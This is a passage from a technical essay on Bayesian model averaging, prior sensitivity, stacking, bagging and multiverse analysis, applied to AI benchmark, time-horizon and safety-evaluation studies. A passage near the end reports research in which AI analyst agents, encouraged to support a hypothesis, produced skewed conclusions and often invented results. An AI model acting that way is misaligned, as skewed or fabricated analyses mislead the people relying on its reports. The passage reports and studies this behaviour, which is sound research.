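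Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, use tempering for a different purpose, which is to protect conclusions against small errors in the structure. They calculate the probability that a structure would produce data close to the observed data, rather than exactly those data. They approximate this by tempering with τ = α / (α + n), where n is the number of observations and the analyst chooses α. If α is 100, then 1,000 observations count as 91 and 10,000 count as 99. The total can never exceed 100, which stops the weights from becoming extreme. But *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) points out that the results depend on α no matter how much data there is. An analyst who uses this method for a near-tie should report the weights for several values of α.

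### Holding out whole families

An analyst can test each structure on groups of items or systems not used to fit it, as METR did with families of tasks, instead of modeling the dependence. This measures how well each structure predicts but does not give a posterior weight, and the result will be imprecise if there are only a few groups.

Analysts can easily choose the wrong families. GSM-Symbolic has three difficulty levels built from the same 100 original questions. Qiu at first split the templates separately within each level, so most of the original questions used for fitting also appeared in the held-out part at another level. Splitting by original question instead barely changed the results for single attempts, but it lowered the estimated correlation for 16 attempts from 0.42 to 0.28.

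A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to what its questions test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) classified the questions in a collection of existing benchmarks and found that 65.1% of the English questions fell outside the advertised subjects of their benchmarks. Holding out every benchmark labeled "math" could therefore leave many math questions in the data used for fitting.

Company names can mislead in the same way. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between a Google system and one from the company Writer, but found that the two chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Grouping systems by developer would have put one in the fitting data and the other in the test data. Analysts can look for pairs like this in the item-level results before deciding which systems to hold out together.

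## How far do the weights depend on the priors and the list of candidates?

When structures are nearly tied, the weights can depend on the priors as much as on the data. Widening the prior on a single parameter, or listing one structure in several versions, can change which of two structures gets more weight. Decisive data remove most of this dependence, but a structure that the analyst left off the list still gets no weight.

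### Why a vague prior counts against an extra parameter

Analysts often choose a wide, or vague, prior so that it won't influence the estimate of a parameter. This works within one structure, where the posterior then follows the likelihood. But the width of the prior matters when comparing structures, because the marginal likelihood averages the fit over the whole prior. A wide prior puts most of its probability on values that fit badly, which lowers the average even if the best-fitting value stays the same.

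This is the Lindley-Bartlett effect, named after two statisticians who wrote about it in 1957. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) recounts that Lindley omitted the width of the prior from the calculation and that Bartlett quickly pointed this out.

Suppose a simple structure fixes a parameter at zero and a larger one estimates it, with a normal prior centered on zero. The estimate is z standard errors from zero, and the prior's standard deviation is r standard errors. If the two structures start out equally probable, the odds in favor of the simple one are

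√(1 + r²) × exp(−z²r² / (2(1 + r²)))

The first factor grows with the width of the prior, and the second shrinks as the estimate moves away from zero. For an estimate two standard errors from zero, the formula gives:

| Prior standard deviation | Estimate under the larger structure | Weight of the larger structure | BMA estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 69% | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 57% | 1.10 |
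| 20 | 2.00 | 27% | 0.54 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 4% | 0.07 |

All values except the weights are in standard errors. With a prior standard deviation of 2, the larger structure, which includes the extra parameter, gets 69% of the weight, the most that any normal prior centered on zero can give it. With a standard deviation of 20, the simple structure gets 73%. Increasing the standard deviation from 20 to 200 barely changes the estimate within the larger structure but cuts that structure's weight from 27% to 4%. Under MAP selection, the reported value drops from about 2 to zero once the prior's standard deviation passes 7, while the BMA estimate falls gradually. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) notes that if the prior's variance is infinite, the simple structure is favored whatever the data.

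The choice between growth curves could depend on this effect, because the quadratic curve has an acceleration parameter that the linear curve lacks. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimated acceleration is two standard errors from zero and that each curve's own date doesn't change with the prior. Widening the prior on acceleration from 2 to 20 standard errors would then move the averaged date for a 125-year horizon from autumn 2030 to late 2031. The MAP date would jump from December 2029 to July 2032.

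The effect multiplies across parameters. A second ability in Ho and colleagues' data would need a loading for each of 38 benchmarks. If the data determined every loading well and the priors were already wide, doubling the standard deviation of all 38 priors would divide the odds for the second ability by 2³⁸, or about 270 billion. We might therefore learn little about AI systems from overwhelming odds for a single ability. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to testing hypotheses about language technology, rightly warns that ratios of marginal likelihoods are highly sensitive to the prior.

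### What a wide prior claims

Harold Jeffreys derived the effect in the 1930s and didn't consider it a flaw. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, explain why. Suppose that with 100 test items, the prior's standard deviation is 2 standard errors. With 10,000 items the standard error is a tenth as large, so the same prior has a standard deviation of 20 standard errors. An estimate that is still two standard errors from zero is also a tenth as large as before. Such a small estimate is surprising if the larger structure led the analyst to expect sizable values, so it should count in favor of the simple structure. Wagenmakers and Ly add that the simple structure only needs a prior more concentrated around zero than its rival's, and needn't fix the parameter at exactly zero.

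Jeffreys's argument seems right, but it requires a prior that describes what the analyst expects, and vague priors often don't. For example, if an item's difficulty, measured in log-odds of success, has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10, then a system of average ability should have a success rate below 1% or above 99% on about 65% of items. Few analysts would expect this of a benchmark they chose.

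*Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions* (Dellaportas, Forster and Ntzoufras, 2012) proposes a correction for analysts who want wide priors. The correction multiplies a structure's prior probability by c^d, where d is its number of parameters and c is the width of their prior relative to a prior that carries as much information as one observation. With 100 observations, the larger structure in the table would get a weight of about 42% for any prior standard deviation of 10 standard errors or more. BIC gives the same figure because it implicitly uses the one-observation prior. The correction makes the weights stable, but the analyst still has to accept BIC's penalty as reasonable.

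### Several versions of one structure

Structures need prior probabilities too. Analysts usually make these equal, and Dellaportas and colleagues observe that analysts rarely choose them with care. With equal probabilities, the weights depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Suppose a list contains ten near-identical variants of one structure and a single rival, and all eleven fit equally well. If each has the same prior probability, the variants together receive 91% of the weight. If the ten variants are treated as one family with the same prior probability as the rival, they together receive 50%. MAP selection has an eleven-way tie in the first case and picks the rival in the second, where the rival has 50% and each variant has 5%.

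Edward George called this problem dilution. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) describes a dilution prior as one that gives a cluster of similar structures a reasonable share of the probability, then divides that share among its members. Economists have similarly used priors that are uniform over theories instead of over regressions.

The analyst must still decide what counts as a family. The four success curves that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average 50% horizon of 10.7 hours are three logistic curves and one Weibull curve. Giving the logistic and Weibull families equal weight raises the average to 10.9 hours. Grouping the curves by whether AI systems share a slope instead gives half the weight to the only shared-slope curve, and the average falls to 9.9 hours. Neither grouping is obviously wrong, but the second seems more useful here because sharing the slope changes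 the horizon more than replacing the logistic shape does.

Dilution may matter more for claims about structure than for predictions. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* reports a comparison of a uniform prior with two alternatives, one of them a dilution prior. All three predicted about equally well but gave very different probabilities that particular variables belonged in the regression. By analogy, changing the prior could have little effect on a forecast of benchmark scores but substantially change the probability that coding is a separate ability.

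### Priors over causal graphs

A uniform prior over causal graphs favors graphs with many arrows, because there are more of them. Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling*, compare it with a sparse prior that divides a graph's probability by n for each arrow, where n is the number of variables:

P(G) ∝ n^(−number of arrows)

For three abilities, the two priors give:

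| Arrows | Number of graphs | Uniform prior | Sparse prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4% | 22% |
| 1 | 6 | 24% | 44% |
| 2 | 12 | 48% | 29% |
| 3 | 6 | 24% | 5% |

Before any data arrive, the probability that two given abilities are directly connected is 64% under the uniform prior and 39% under the sparse one. In the invented example with reasoning, instruction following and mathematics, the sparse prior would lower the probability of a direct link between reasoning and mathematics from 10% to about 4%. The probability of an arrow from instruction following to mathematics would barely change, from 65% to 66%, because reversing an arrow doesn't change the number of arrows.

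Sparse priors have done well in tests. In *On Structure Priors for Learning Bayesian Networks* (2019), Eggeling, Viinikka and colleagues tried to recover four known networks of 20 to 37 variables from simulated data. When the samples were small, every prior that favored simpler graphs did better than the uniform prior. One of them greatly reduced false connections and also reduced the number of arrows pointing the wrong way, though it missed a few more true connections. But the true networks were sparse (Alarm, for example, has 46 arrows among 37 variables, out of a possible 666), and nobody knows whether AI abilities are connected as sparsely.

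A strong penalty can also hide real effects. In *Concentration of Posterior Probabilities and Normalized L0 Criteria in Regression*, Rossell (2018) warns that very sparse priors on structures and very wide priors on parameters both penalize complexity regardless of the data. In the paper's regression examples, such priors substantially reduced the power to detect real effects, even though there were only 5 to 20 of them. The strength of the penalty is therefore a choice worth reporting, particularly where software lets the analyst tune it, as in *Joint Causal Structure and Cluster Discovery Using Variational Inference* (2026).

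An analyst also can't count on more data to remove the influence of the priors on the parameters. Correia et al. (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Prior Dependence in Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, studied a popular score for graphs of categorical variables, in which the user sets the strength of the prior. They found that the amount of data needed to make the chosen graph robust to this setting was "prohibitively large".

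### Structures that nobody listed

Posterior weights add up to 1 over the list, whatever the list contains. A structure that isn't on the list has a prior probability of zero, and no data can raise its probability. Every BMA probability is therefore conditional on the list. For example, weights based on the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's comparison of one, three and four abilities would not show how probable two or five abilities are.

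Leaving a good structure off the list can reverse the conclusion, and the weights on the other structures don't show that it is missing. In the earlier example, averaging over four structures put AI system A ahead of B by 1.9 points. If we add a fifth structure with an estimated gap of −2 points and a BIC of 994, which beats the previous best by six, it gets 89% of the weight. The average gap becomes −1.6 points, which puts B ahead.

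METR's list of success curves had a gap of this kind. It included a shared slope and flexible curves, but not the combination of the two, which Nguyen and Fithian later found to predict better. They think METR's flexible curves probably fell short because METR fitted one to each system separately. When two modelling features each look promising, an analyst should also try a model that combines them.

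Moss's list of growth curves also left out a candidate, a line with a bend in it. In a comment on Moss's analysis, Korenblit reports fitting this line, with the bend in early 2024 and a slope more than seven times as steep afterward. The bent line received 64% of the stacking weight and the straight line 36%, but the two fitted almost equally well, and Korenblit calls the result a lean and not a clear win. Even so, the bent line belongs on the list, because under it the recent speed-up is a single change in slope rather than steady acceleration.

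*Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019) points out that the probability of even the best structure falls as the list of candidates grows, which tempts analysts to exclude structures that might matter. Analysts can avoid much of this problem by combining the weights of structures that give the same answer. They can also build one larger structure that contains the others as special cases, which *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) recommends over averaging a long list of weak ones.

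Analysts can look for patterns that every candidate misses. Plotting predicted success rates against observed ones can reveal a gap in the list even when the weights look conclusive. When Nguyen and Fithian did this at each task length, their flexible curve followed GPT-4o's results more closely than the logistic did. Setting aside some probability for "none of these" doesn't fill such a gap, because an unspecified structure has no marginal likelihood.

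### Stated and hidden priors

An analysis still depends on priors if the analyst avoids BMA. MAP selection uses the same weights as BMA, so it depends on the same priors. An analyst who fits only one curve has in effect given it a prior probability of 1. Subjective Bayesians, who regard a prior as a statement of belief, argue that every analysis depends on such choices and that it is better to state them openly.

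METR's coding mistake is an example of a hidden prior. The penalty on steep slopes had the same effect as a normal prior centered on a slope of zero, which would mean that task length makes no difference to success. If METR had stated this as a prior, someone would probably have objected.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that pulling each system's slope toward the average would make more sense. When METR tried this, predictions of held-out results kept improving as the pull grew stronger, until all systems had the same slope. Separate slopes and a shared slope are therefore two ends of a scale, and the prior on how much slopes vary determines where an analysis falls on it. An analyst could estimate that variation directly instead of weighing the two extremes.

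Stating a prior over structures lets readers who disagree with a growth forecast substitute their own weights, which they couldn't do if the forecast came from one curve with no explanation. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss writes of the choice of curve, "Your priors rule here." Moss gives the example of someone who is sure that growth is accelerating and splits the probability evenly between the quadratic and power-law curves. If the data leave those weights unchanged, the probability of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 is roughly 80%. Someone who gives half the probability to the linear curve gets roughly 40%.

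The reply is less convincing for priors on parameters. If a reader wants to change the prior probability of a structure, they can recompute the weights with a pocket calculator, but changing the width of a parameter's prior usually means refitting the structure. The analyst should therefore state the prior on each parameter and also show how the weights change under other priors.

### How to check the sensitivity of the weights

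A prior-sensitivity check repeats the analysis under different reasonable priors. *Bayesian Data Analysis in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2018) stresses that the aim of the check is to understand the statistical model, not to choose a prior, and that analysts should describe every analysis they tried.

The analyst first simulates scores from each prior and discards any prior that produces absurd ones, such as a benchmark on which almost every item is trivial or impossible. The next step is to vary the width of the priors on parameters that only some structures have, along with the prior probabilities of the structures and the way they are grouped into families. For each combination, the analyst recomputes both the weights and the answer to the question of interest. For the estimate two standard errors from zero, the weight of the larger structure would be:

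| Prior standard deviation | Prior probability 25% | Prior probability 50% | Prior probability 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 42% | 69% | 87% |
| 5 standard errors | 31% | 57% | 80% |
| 20 standard errors | 11% | 27% | 52% |

Reporting only 69% would be misleading here, so the analyst should report the range from 11% to 87%. If the estimate were five standard errors from zero, all nine weights would exceed 99.9% and the choice of prior would hardly matter. A wide range of weights also matters little if the structures give the same answer.

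Moss did no such check, and didn't expect the priors to matter much with so much data. That expectation is reasonable for each curve's forecast, but not for posterior weights on the curves. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) found that its conclusions were robust to most assumptions but sometimes changed with the prior on one parameter, which controls how common extreme differences between classifiers are.

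Refitting every model for each prior can be slow, but *Computational approaches for empirical Bayes methods and Bayesian sensitivity analysis* (2012) offers ways to compare a range of priors without a separate run for each. *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023) computed 162,000 posterior weights for one comparison of complex structures. The weights were fairly robust to rescaling the priors but varied substantially with the approximation used to compute them, so an analyst who relies on approximate weights should repeat the approximation too.

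## What can be used instead of posterior weights?

The main alternatives are stacking, bagged posteriors and multiverse analysis. Stacking chooses weights to improve prediction, bagged posteriors keep the weights from jumping between extremes, and multiverse analysis reports the result of every defensible analysis without weighting any. All three remain useful when no candidate structure is true, but none gives the probability that a structure is true.

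### Stacking

To stack a set of structures, the analyst leaves out one result, fits structure k to all the others, and records the probability it gives to the missing result. This is p(y_i | y_−i, S_k), where y_i is the missing result and y_−i is the rest of the data. After doing this for every result and every structure, the analyst finds the weights that maximize the log score of the combined prediction:

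Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p(y_i | y_−i, S_k)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the combination is a probability distribution. The analyst then fits every structure to all the data and averages their predictions using these weights.

A posterior weight depends on how well a structure predicts the whole data set by itself. Stacking scores the mixture on each result, so a structure can get weight by predicting well where the others predict badly.

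For the fair coin that landed heads 516 times in 1,000 tosses, BMA puts almost all its weight on the candidate that sets the probability of heads at 0.8 and almost none on the one that sets it at 0.2. Stacking gives the 0.8 candidate a weight of 53% and the 0.2 candidate 47%, because that mixture forecasts a 51.6% chance of heads, which matches the observed frequency. The 53% is the 0.8 candidate's share of the mixture, not the probability that the candidate is true, which is zero because the coin is fair. Le and Clarke similarly interpret stacking weights as a label for one possible combination of predictors, and they prove that in large samples these weights minimize the expected prediction loss.

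They also show that requiring the weights to add up to 1 can distort combinations of single-number predictions. Suppose a score is the sum of two unrelated influences, and each structure includes only one of them. The best weights are then 1 and 1, but the constraint reduces them to a half each, which halves the prediction. An analyst in this position would do better to build one structure that includes both influences. Yao and colleagues, who extended stacking from single numbers to whole probability distributions, also prefer a larger structure when the analyst can build one.

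Leaving out every result in turn could require thousands of refits. Yao and colleagues instead fit each structure once and reweight its posterior draws to approximate the effect of removing a result, refitting only where a diagnostic shows the approximation is unreliable. With benchmark data, leaving out whole families of related items is safer.

### Turning prediction scores into odds

Pseudo-BMA is a simpler method that puts leave-one-out prediction scores where BMA would put log marginal likelihoods:

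w_k ∝ exp(ELPD_k)

A gap of 6 points, about the largest among Moss's four growth curves, becomes odds of e^6, or about 400 to 1, and the leading structure gets 99.8% of the weight. But the gap is estimated from a limited number of results, and the formula doesn't account for its standard error. If the standard error is also 6, the gap is only one standard error from zero, and a different sample could easily reverse it.

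The bootstrap version, pseudo-BMA+, corrects for this. It gives each result in the data a random weight, recomputes the ELPDs, and converts them into weights on the structures. It repeats this many times and averages the answers. If the gap varies roughly normally, the leading structure gets:

| Standard error of a 6-point gap | Pseudo-BMA | Pseudo-BMA+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 96% |
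| 6 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 69% |

With a standard error of 6, the odds fall from 400 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Simecek and colleagues fitted item response curves to HoF-Bench, where the lead was 5.6 points with a standard error of 6.3. Pseudo-BMA would give odds of 270 to 1 for that lead, and pseudo-BMA+ would give about 4 to 1.

### How stacking does in simulations

Yao and colleagues drew data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models had the same standard deviation but whole-number means from 1 to 8, so none matched the true distribution. As the sample grew from 3 to 200, BMA's weight concentrated on the candidate with mean 3, while stacking's weight stayed spread over more than one candidate. Across 500 repetitions, stacking predicted new data better at every sample size except the very smallest.

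In the long run, BMA's forecast loses 0.08 points of log score per observation compared with the true distribution. The best mixture, which puts about 62% of the weight on mean 3 and 38% on mean 4, loses only about 0.01.

The researchers then added extra copies of the candidate with mean 4. Stacking's predictions didn't change, because a copy doesn't make any new mixtures possible. BMA's predictions got worse as it gave the copies more and more weight. For example, if 15 observations average 3.4, BMA gives mean 4 a total weight of 18% when it is listed once and 69% when it is listed ten times. Stacking therefore avoids the dilution problem without a special prior.

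In another test, 15 predictors each had a small effect on the outcome, and each candidate model used only one of them. With samples of 5 to 200, stacking predicted better than BMA, both versions of pseudo-BMA and picking a single model. BMA did better than picking one, but this advantage disappeared in large samples as its weights concentrated on a single model. Pseudo-BMA+ did better than plain pseudo-BMA throughout.

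The results were different when the true structure was on the list. In large samples, stacking and both versions of pseudo-BMA put nearly all their weight on it, but BMA did much worse. Yao and colleagues attribute BMA's poor performance to the parameter priors, so this is evidence against BMA with carelessly chosen priors more than against BMA itself.

Stacking was unstable in very small samples. The researchers found leave-one-out scores unreliable with fewer than five observations per parameter. Ho and colleagues' capability model has barely more than five, and the four-ability extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index has far fewer. The threshold comes from regression and may not carry over exactly, but stacking weights for models like these deserve some suspicion.

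In their example closest to a success curve, Yao and colleagues fitted eight curves to the probability that a household would switch to a safer well, using data from 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells contained unsafe levels of arsenic. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible curve, but it also gave 9% to a simple logistic curve, which is a special case of the flexible one. The flexible curve dipped implausibly for households very close to a safe well, and including the logistic curve made the dip a little shallower. A flexible success curve could be similarly implausible for the shortest and longest tasks.

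### When a language model writes the candidates

In Large Language Bayes, a user describes a problem in ordinary language and a language model writes the candidate structures as short programs. The method then fits each program to the data and combines them by BMA. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the posterior weights with stacking because there is no reason to expect any of the programs to be true.

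The researchers tested stacking on expected annual losses from three natural hazards in US counties. For each hazard, a language model wrote 250 programs. The researchers discarded duplicates and programs that didn't run, then fitted the rest on 20 counties and tested the predictions on 10. They approximated the leave-one-out scores with a lower bound and added a penalty that pulls the stacking weights toward the BMA weights.

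| Hazard | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | BMA test score | Stacking test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 100% | 76%, 24% | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flooding | 100% | 59%, 41% | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 99.8% | 67%, 33% | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA put almost all its weight on one program each time, while stacking spread its weight over two or three and predicted equally well. For hurricanes, the programs that received most of the stacking weight did not include the one BMA weighted most heavily. The posterior weight of 100% was therefore a poor guide to whether other programs could predict as well.

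Bhide and colleagues conclude that stacking represents uncertainty about the structure better, but acknowledge that they haven't shown that the new weights match the true uncertainty. The flooding result is a reason for caution. Moving 41% of the weight to a second program left the test score unchanged to three decimal places, so the two programs probably make almost identical predictions. If so, the split between them doesn't represent a disagreement about flooding. The score is also very low, and reweighting can't fix that when all the candidates predict badly. Even if −370 is the total for all ten counties, it comes to −37 per county. The losses were in millions of dollars, and a forecast spread evenly from zero to a trillion dollars would have scored about −14 per county.

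### Runs that settle on different solutions

Stacking can also combine several runs of one computation. In *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) start multiple runs from widely spread points and stack the solutions as if they came from separate model structures. If the number of runs is large, they first group those that reach the same solution. They then add runs until the combined prediction stops improving.

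In one of their examples, half the data cluster around 10 and half around −10, but the model allows only one center. With 100 observations, the posterior puts almost all its probability on the solution near 10, which fits only half the data. Stacking gives that solution a weight of 0.52. In another example, 30 runs of a program that sorts the words of *Pride and Prejudice* into topics reached different solutions. The stacked average gave held-out words about 22% more probability than the best single run did. BMA-style weighting put nearly all the weight on one run, which often wasn't the best.

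The number of runs that reach a solution has no effect on its stacking weight, so stacking avoids the mistake of reading six runs out of ten as a 60% probability. But the researchers stress that these weights are not the posterior probabilities of the solutions. Stacking would also do little to help choose between the two solutions of the four-ability extension, which fit the existing scores equally well. If two solutions predict each available score equally well, any split of the weight between them gives the same stacking score.

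Stacking weights have a similar problem when growth curves are used to forecast. The weights depend on how well each curve predicts a result left out of the fit, from the same period as the rest of the data. The linear and quadratic curves nearly agree over that period but give very different forecasts. The 64% weight that Korenblit's stacking gave a bent line reflects predictions of past results and doesn't make the line's forecast 64% likely to be right. A more relevant test is to fit each curve to systems released before a certain date and score it on later ones. That would test forecasts over months, and the analyst would still have to assume that the same weights suit forecasts over years.

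### Bagged posteriors

The bootstrap can show that posterior weights are unstable, as it did for Oelrich and colleagues. Bagging uses the same resampling to produce steadier weights. The analyst averages the posterior weights from B resampled data sets:

bagged weight of structure k = (1/B) Σ_b w_k(D_b)

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, found that about 100 resampled data sets were enough. If the original data set has N observations, they suggest drawing N^0.95 observations for each resampled set by default, or N^0.75 if the models are probably quite wrong and there is plenty of data. With 1,000 original observations, each resampled set would have about 708 or 178.

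The table applies the methods to the coin with candidates of 0.2 and 0.8, for two equally unremarkable sets of 1,000 tosses:

| Method | Weight on 0.8 after 516 heads | Weight on 0.8 after 484 heads | Forecasts of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMA | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 80% and 20% |
| Bagging, 1,000 tosses per resample | 84% | 16% | 71% and 29% |
| Bagging, 178 tosses per resample | 66% | 34% | 60% and 40% |
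| Stacking | 53% | 47% | 52% and 48% |

Pseudo-BMA+ would give about the same weights as the first kind of bagging. Stacking gives the best forecasts, as expected, since it is the only one of these methods that directly optimizes prediction. Bagging is more useful to an analyst who wants to know how strongly the data favor one structure and whether another sample would favor it too.

Huggins and Miller prove that when two structures are equally good and the sample is large, a bagged weight based on full-sized resamples is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while one based on much smaller resamples approaches a half. If one structure is better by two standard errors, the ordinary posterior overwhelmingly favors the worse one in about 1 data set in 50. By their formula, bagging gives the worse structure more than 90% of the weight in about 1 data set in 2,000. They report this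 figure as 7 in 100,000, which doesn't match the formula, but either rate is a large improvement on the ordinary posterior.

They also reconstructed the evolutionary tree of 13 whale species and the hippopotamus under five sets of assumptions about how DNA or proteins change. For each set, they collected the trees that together held 99% of the posterior probability. With ordinary posteriors, the simplest set shared at most 0.2% of its probability with any other, so analysts using different assumptions would have contradicted each other. With bagging, every pair overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. Posteriors can also overlap because they are very vague, but that doesn't seem to be the main explanation here, since with full-sized resamples each pair had only 3 to 11 trees in common.

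Bagging also works for parameters. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) finds that ordinary intervals reproduce especially badly when the number of parameters grows with the data, as it does in item response models, where each new AI system or item adds parameters. *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (2019) develops bagging as a way to detect poor fit. If the model structure is right and each resample is as large as the original dataset, a parameter's bagged variance should be about twice its ordinary variance. A much larger ratio is a sign that the ordinary interval is too narrow.

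Refitting the models to resampled data takes about 100 times as much computation, though the refits can run in parallel, and the resulting weights are slightly too cautious when one of the candidates is true. Huggins and Miller's theory assumes independent observations, so it doesn't cover resampling whole families of benchmark items, though doing so is sensible.

### Multiverse analysis

Some analytical choices can't receive posterior weights. For example, many benchmarks use a language model as a judge, and different instructions to the judge produce different verdicts. Because the verdicts are the data, each set of instructions produces a different data set, and marginal likelihoods can't be compared across different data sets. A multiverse analysis handles such choices by running every reasonable combination of them and reporting all the results.

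Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, did this for Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a judge compares two systems' answers. Yorke used the same 500 prompts and the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini in every run, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge's instructions varied in three ways, with two options for each, which made eight versions. Yorke ran each version at least twice, for 17 runs in total. Scores above 50 favor GPT-4.1 mini, which scored about 53 under the default instructions.

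| Change to the default instructions | Change in score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over unchanged reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 1 point | 21.2% | – |
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Give only a verdict, without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results had the same outcome (a win for either system or a tie) in all 17 runs. Without the unchanged reruns, a reader might attribute all of the 23.3% to the coding description, when most of it is noise in the judge. Even this noise can change a ranking, as three identical runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 systems.

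The eight average scores fall into two groups. GPT-4.1 mini comes out ahead under the four sets of instructions that ask for reasoning, scoring 53 to 54, and just behind under the four that ask only for a verdict, scoring 49.4 to 49.9. The average of all eight is 51.5, which no set of instructions produced. Reporting both groups is more informative because readers can see that the winner depends on whether the instructions ask for reasoning. It doesn't show which group is right, because the study had almost no verdicts independently known to be correct to check against.

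A multiverse can also cover the whole analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents using four language models a data set, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and left the other decisions to them. One of the three data sets came from METR's randomized trial of AI coding assistance, and the agents had to decide whether the assistance made tasks take longer. Another AI checked every analysis for errors such as invented results, and 3,303 of 4,946 runs passed.

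The agents often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. On a question about television news and political views, even the analyses that passed the checker found effects in opposite directions. The agents' conclusions also depended on their instructions. The researchers told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher in the second group, with the largest gap on the METR data. The checker rejected 57% of the analyses from the agents with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those from agents with neutral instructions. Rejecting these analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it.

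These results show why the share of analyses that reach a conclusion isn't the probability that the conclusion is true. Anyone can raise the share by running more analyses of the kind that favors the conclusion, just as listing a structure ten times raises its posterior weight. Bertran and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the full spread of results and the exact prompts. The analyst also has to decide which analyses count as reasonable, and those analyses may all share an error, as METR's success curves did.

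Analyses that fail belong in the report too. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis to computational social science, finds that computational failures are much more common than published studies suggest. Dropping the simulations in which one of METR's curves never crossed 50% from a chart without saying so would make the results look more reliable than they are.

Bertran and colleagues also used their agents to test a published analysis. They gave the agents one human team's documented method for studying racial bias among soccer referees and let them make the choices it left open. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the undocumented choices had mattered little. The same test on a published time horizon would show how much the figure depends on undocumented choices.

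## How does averaging change a safety decision?

Averaging can turn a decision to deploy an AI system into a decision to hold it back, because a statistical model that is probably wrong can still account for most of the expected harm. HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for analyzing evaluations, compares several statistical models and bases its conclusions on the one that fits best, rather than averaging across them.

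### How HiBayES compares structures

HiBayES treats evaluation results as nested: attempts belong to items, items to benchmarks, and benchmarks to domains such as coding. To compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks, Luettgau and colleagues used

log-odds of success = overall mean + system effect + domain effect + benchmark effect

The fit estimates how much effects vary in each layer, which pulls the estimate for a benchmark with few results toward the estimates for related benchmarks. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark (95% intervals of 47–53% against 34–40%), and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions (80–83% against 75–78%). Ordinary t-tests also showed both differences, so the main benefit here was a clearer estimate of their size.

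The framework counts two systems as different if their intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. The equivalence rule is risky in safety work because a developer could make a new system look no more dangerous than the last one by testing it less. For example, testing the new system on only a handful of tasks might give an interval of 5% to 45%, which contains the old system's interval of 15% to 25%. The rule would count the two as equivalent, even though the new system could be twice as capable.

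To find out whether more reasoning effort improves performance, the researchers compared three structures on 11,650 results from four systems on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Two structures were binomial, one with effort and one without. The third included effort and used a beta-binomial distribution, to allow for systems that pass or fail every attempt at a task. The beta-binomial had the best score on WAIC, a criterion that estimates predictive accuracy, and the researchers took all their estimates of the effect of effort from it. Effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

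Reporting one structure does no harm if its lead is large, and the researchers describe the beta-binomial fit as substantially better. But they didn't compare it with a beta-binomial structure that leaves out effort, so its better fit may come from the distribution and not from effort. Most of the estimated effects for o1 and o3-mini have intervals that exclude zero, which is better evidence that effort matters.

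The software's documentation also encourages analysts to pick the best-scoring structure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Getting Started* guide suggests fitting several structures to "find out which one is the best fit". An example in its reference guide, *Statistical Models*, compares two structures with different priors on the variation between groups. The software saves the fitted structures, so an analyst could average their estimates without refitting them.

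### How often a system refuses harmful requests

Uncertainty matters even within a single structure. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, gave GPT-4o mini 100 harmful requests. It refused 98 of them when it always chose the most probable next word. In normal use, however, a system picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The researchers therefore generated 50 answers to each request and estimated a separate refusal probability for each one. With their prior, r refusals in n attempts give the posterior

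Beta(0.5 + r, 0.5 + n − r)

The most probable number of requests with a refusal probability above 95% was 94. At least one request was hardly ever refused, which the single run could not have shown.

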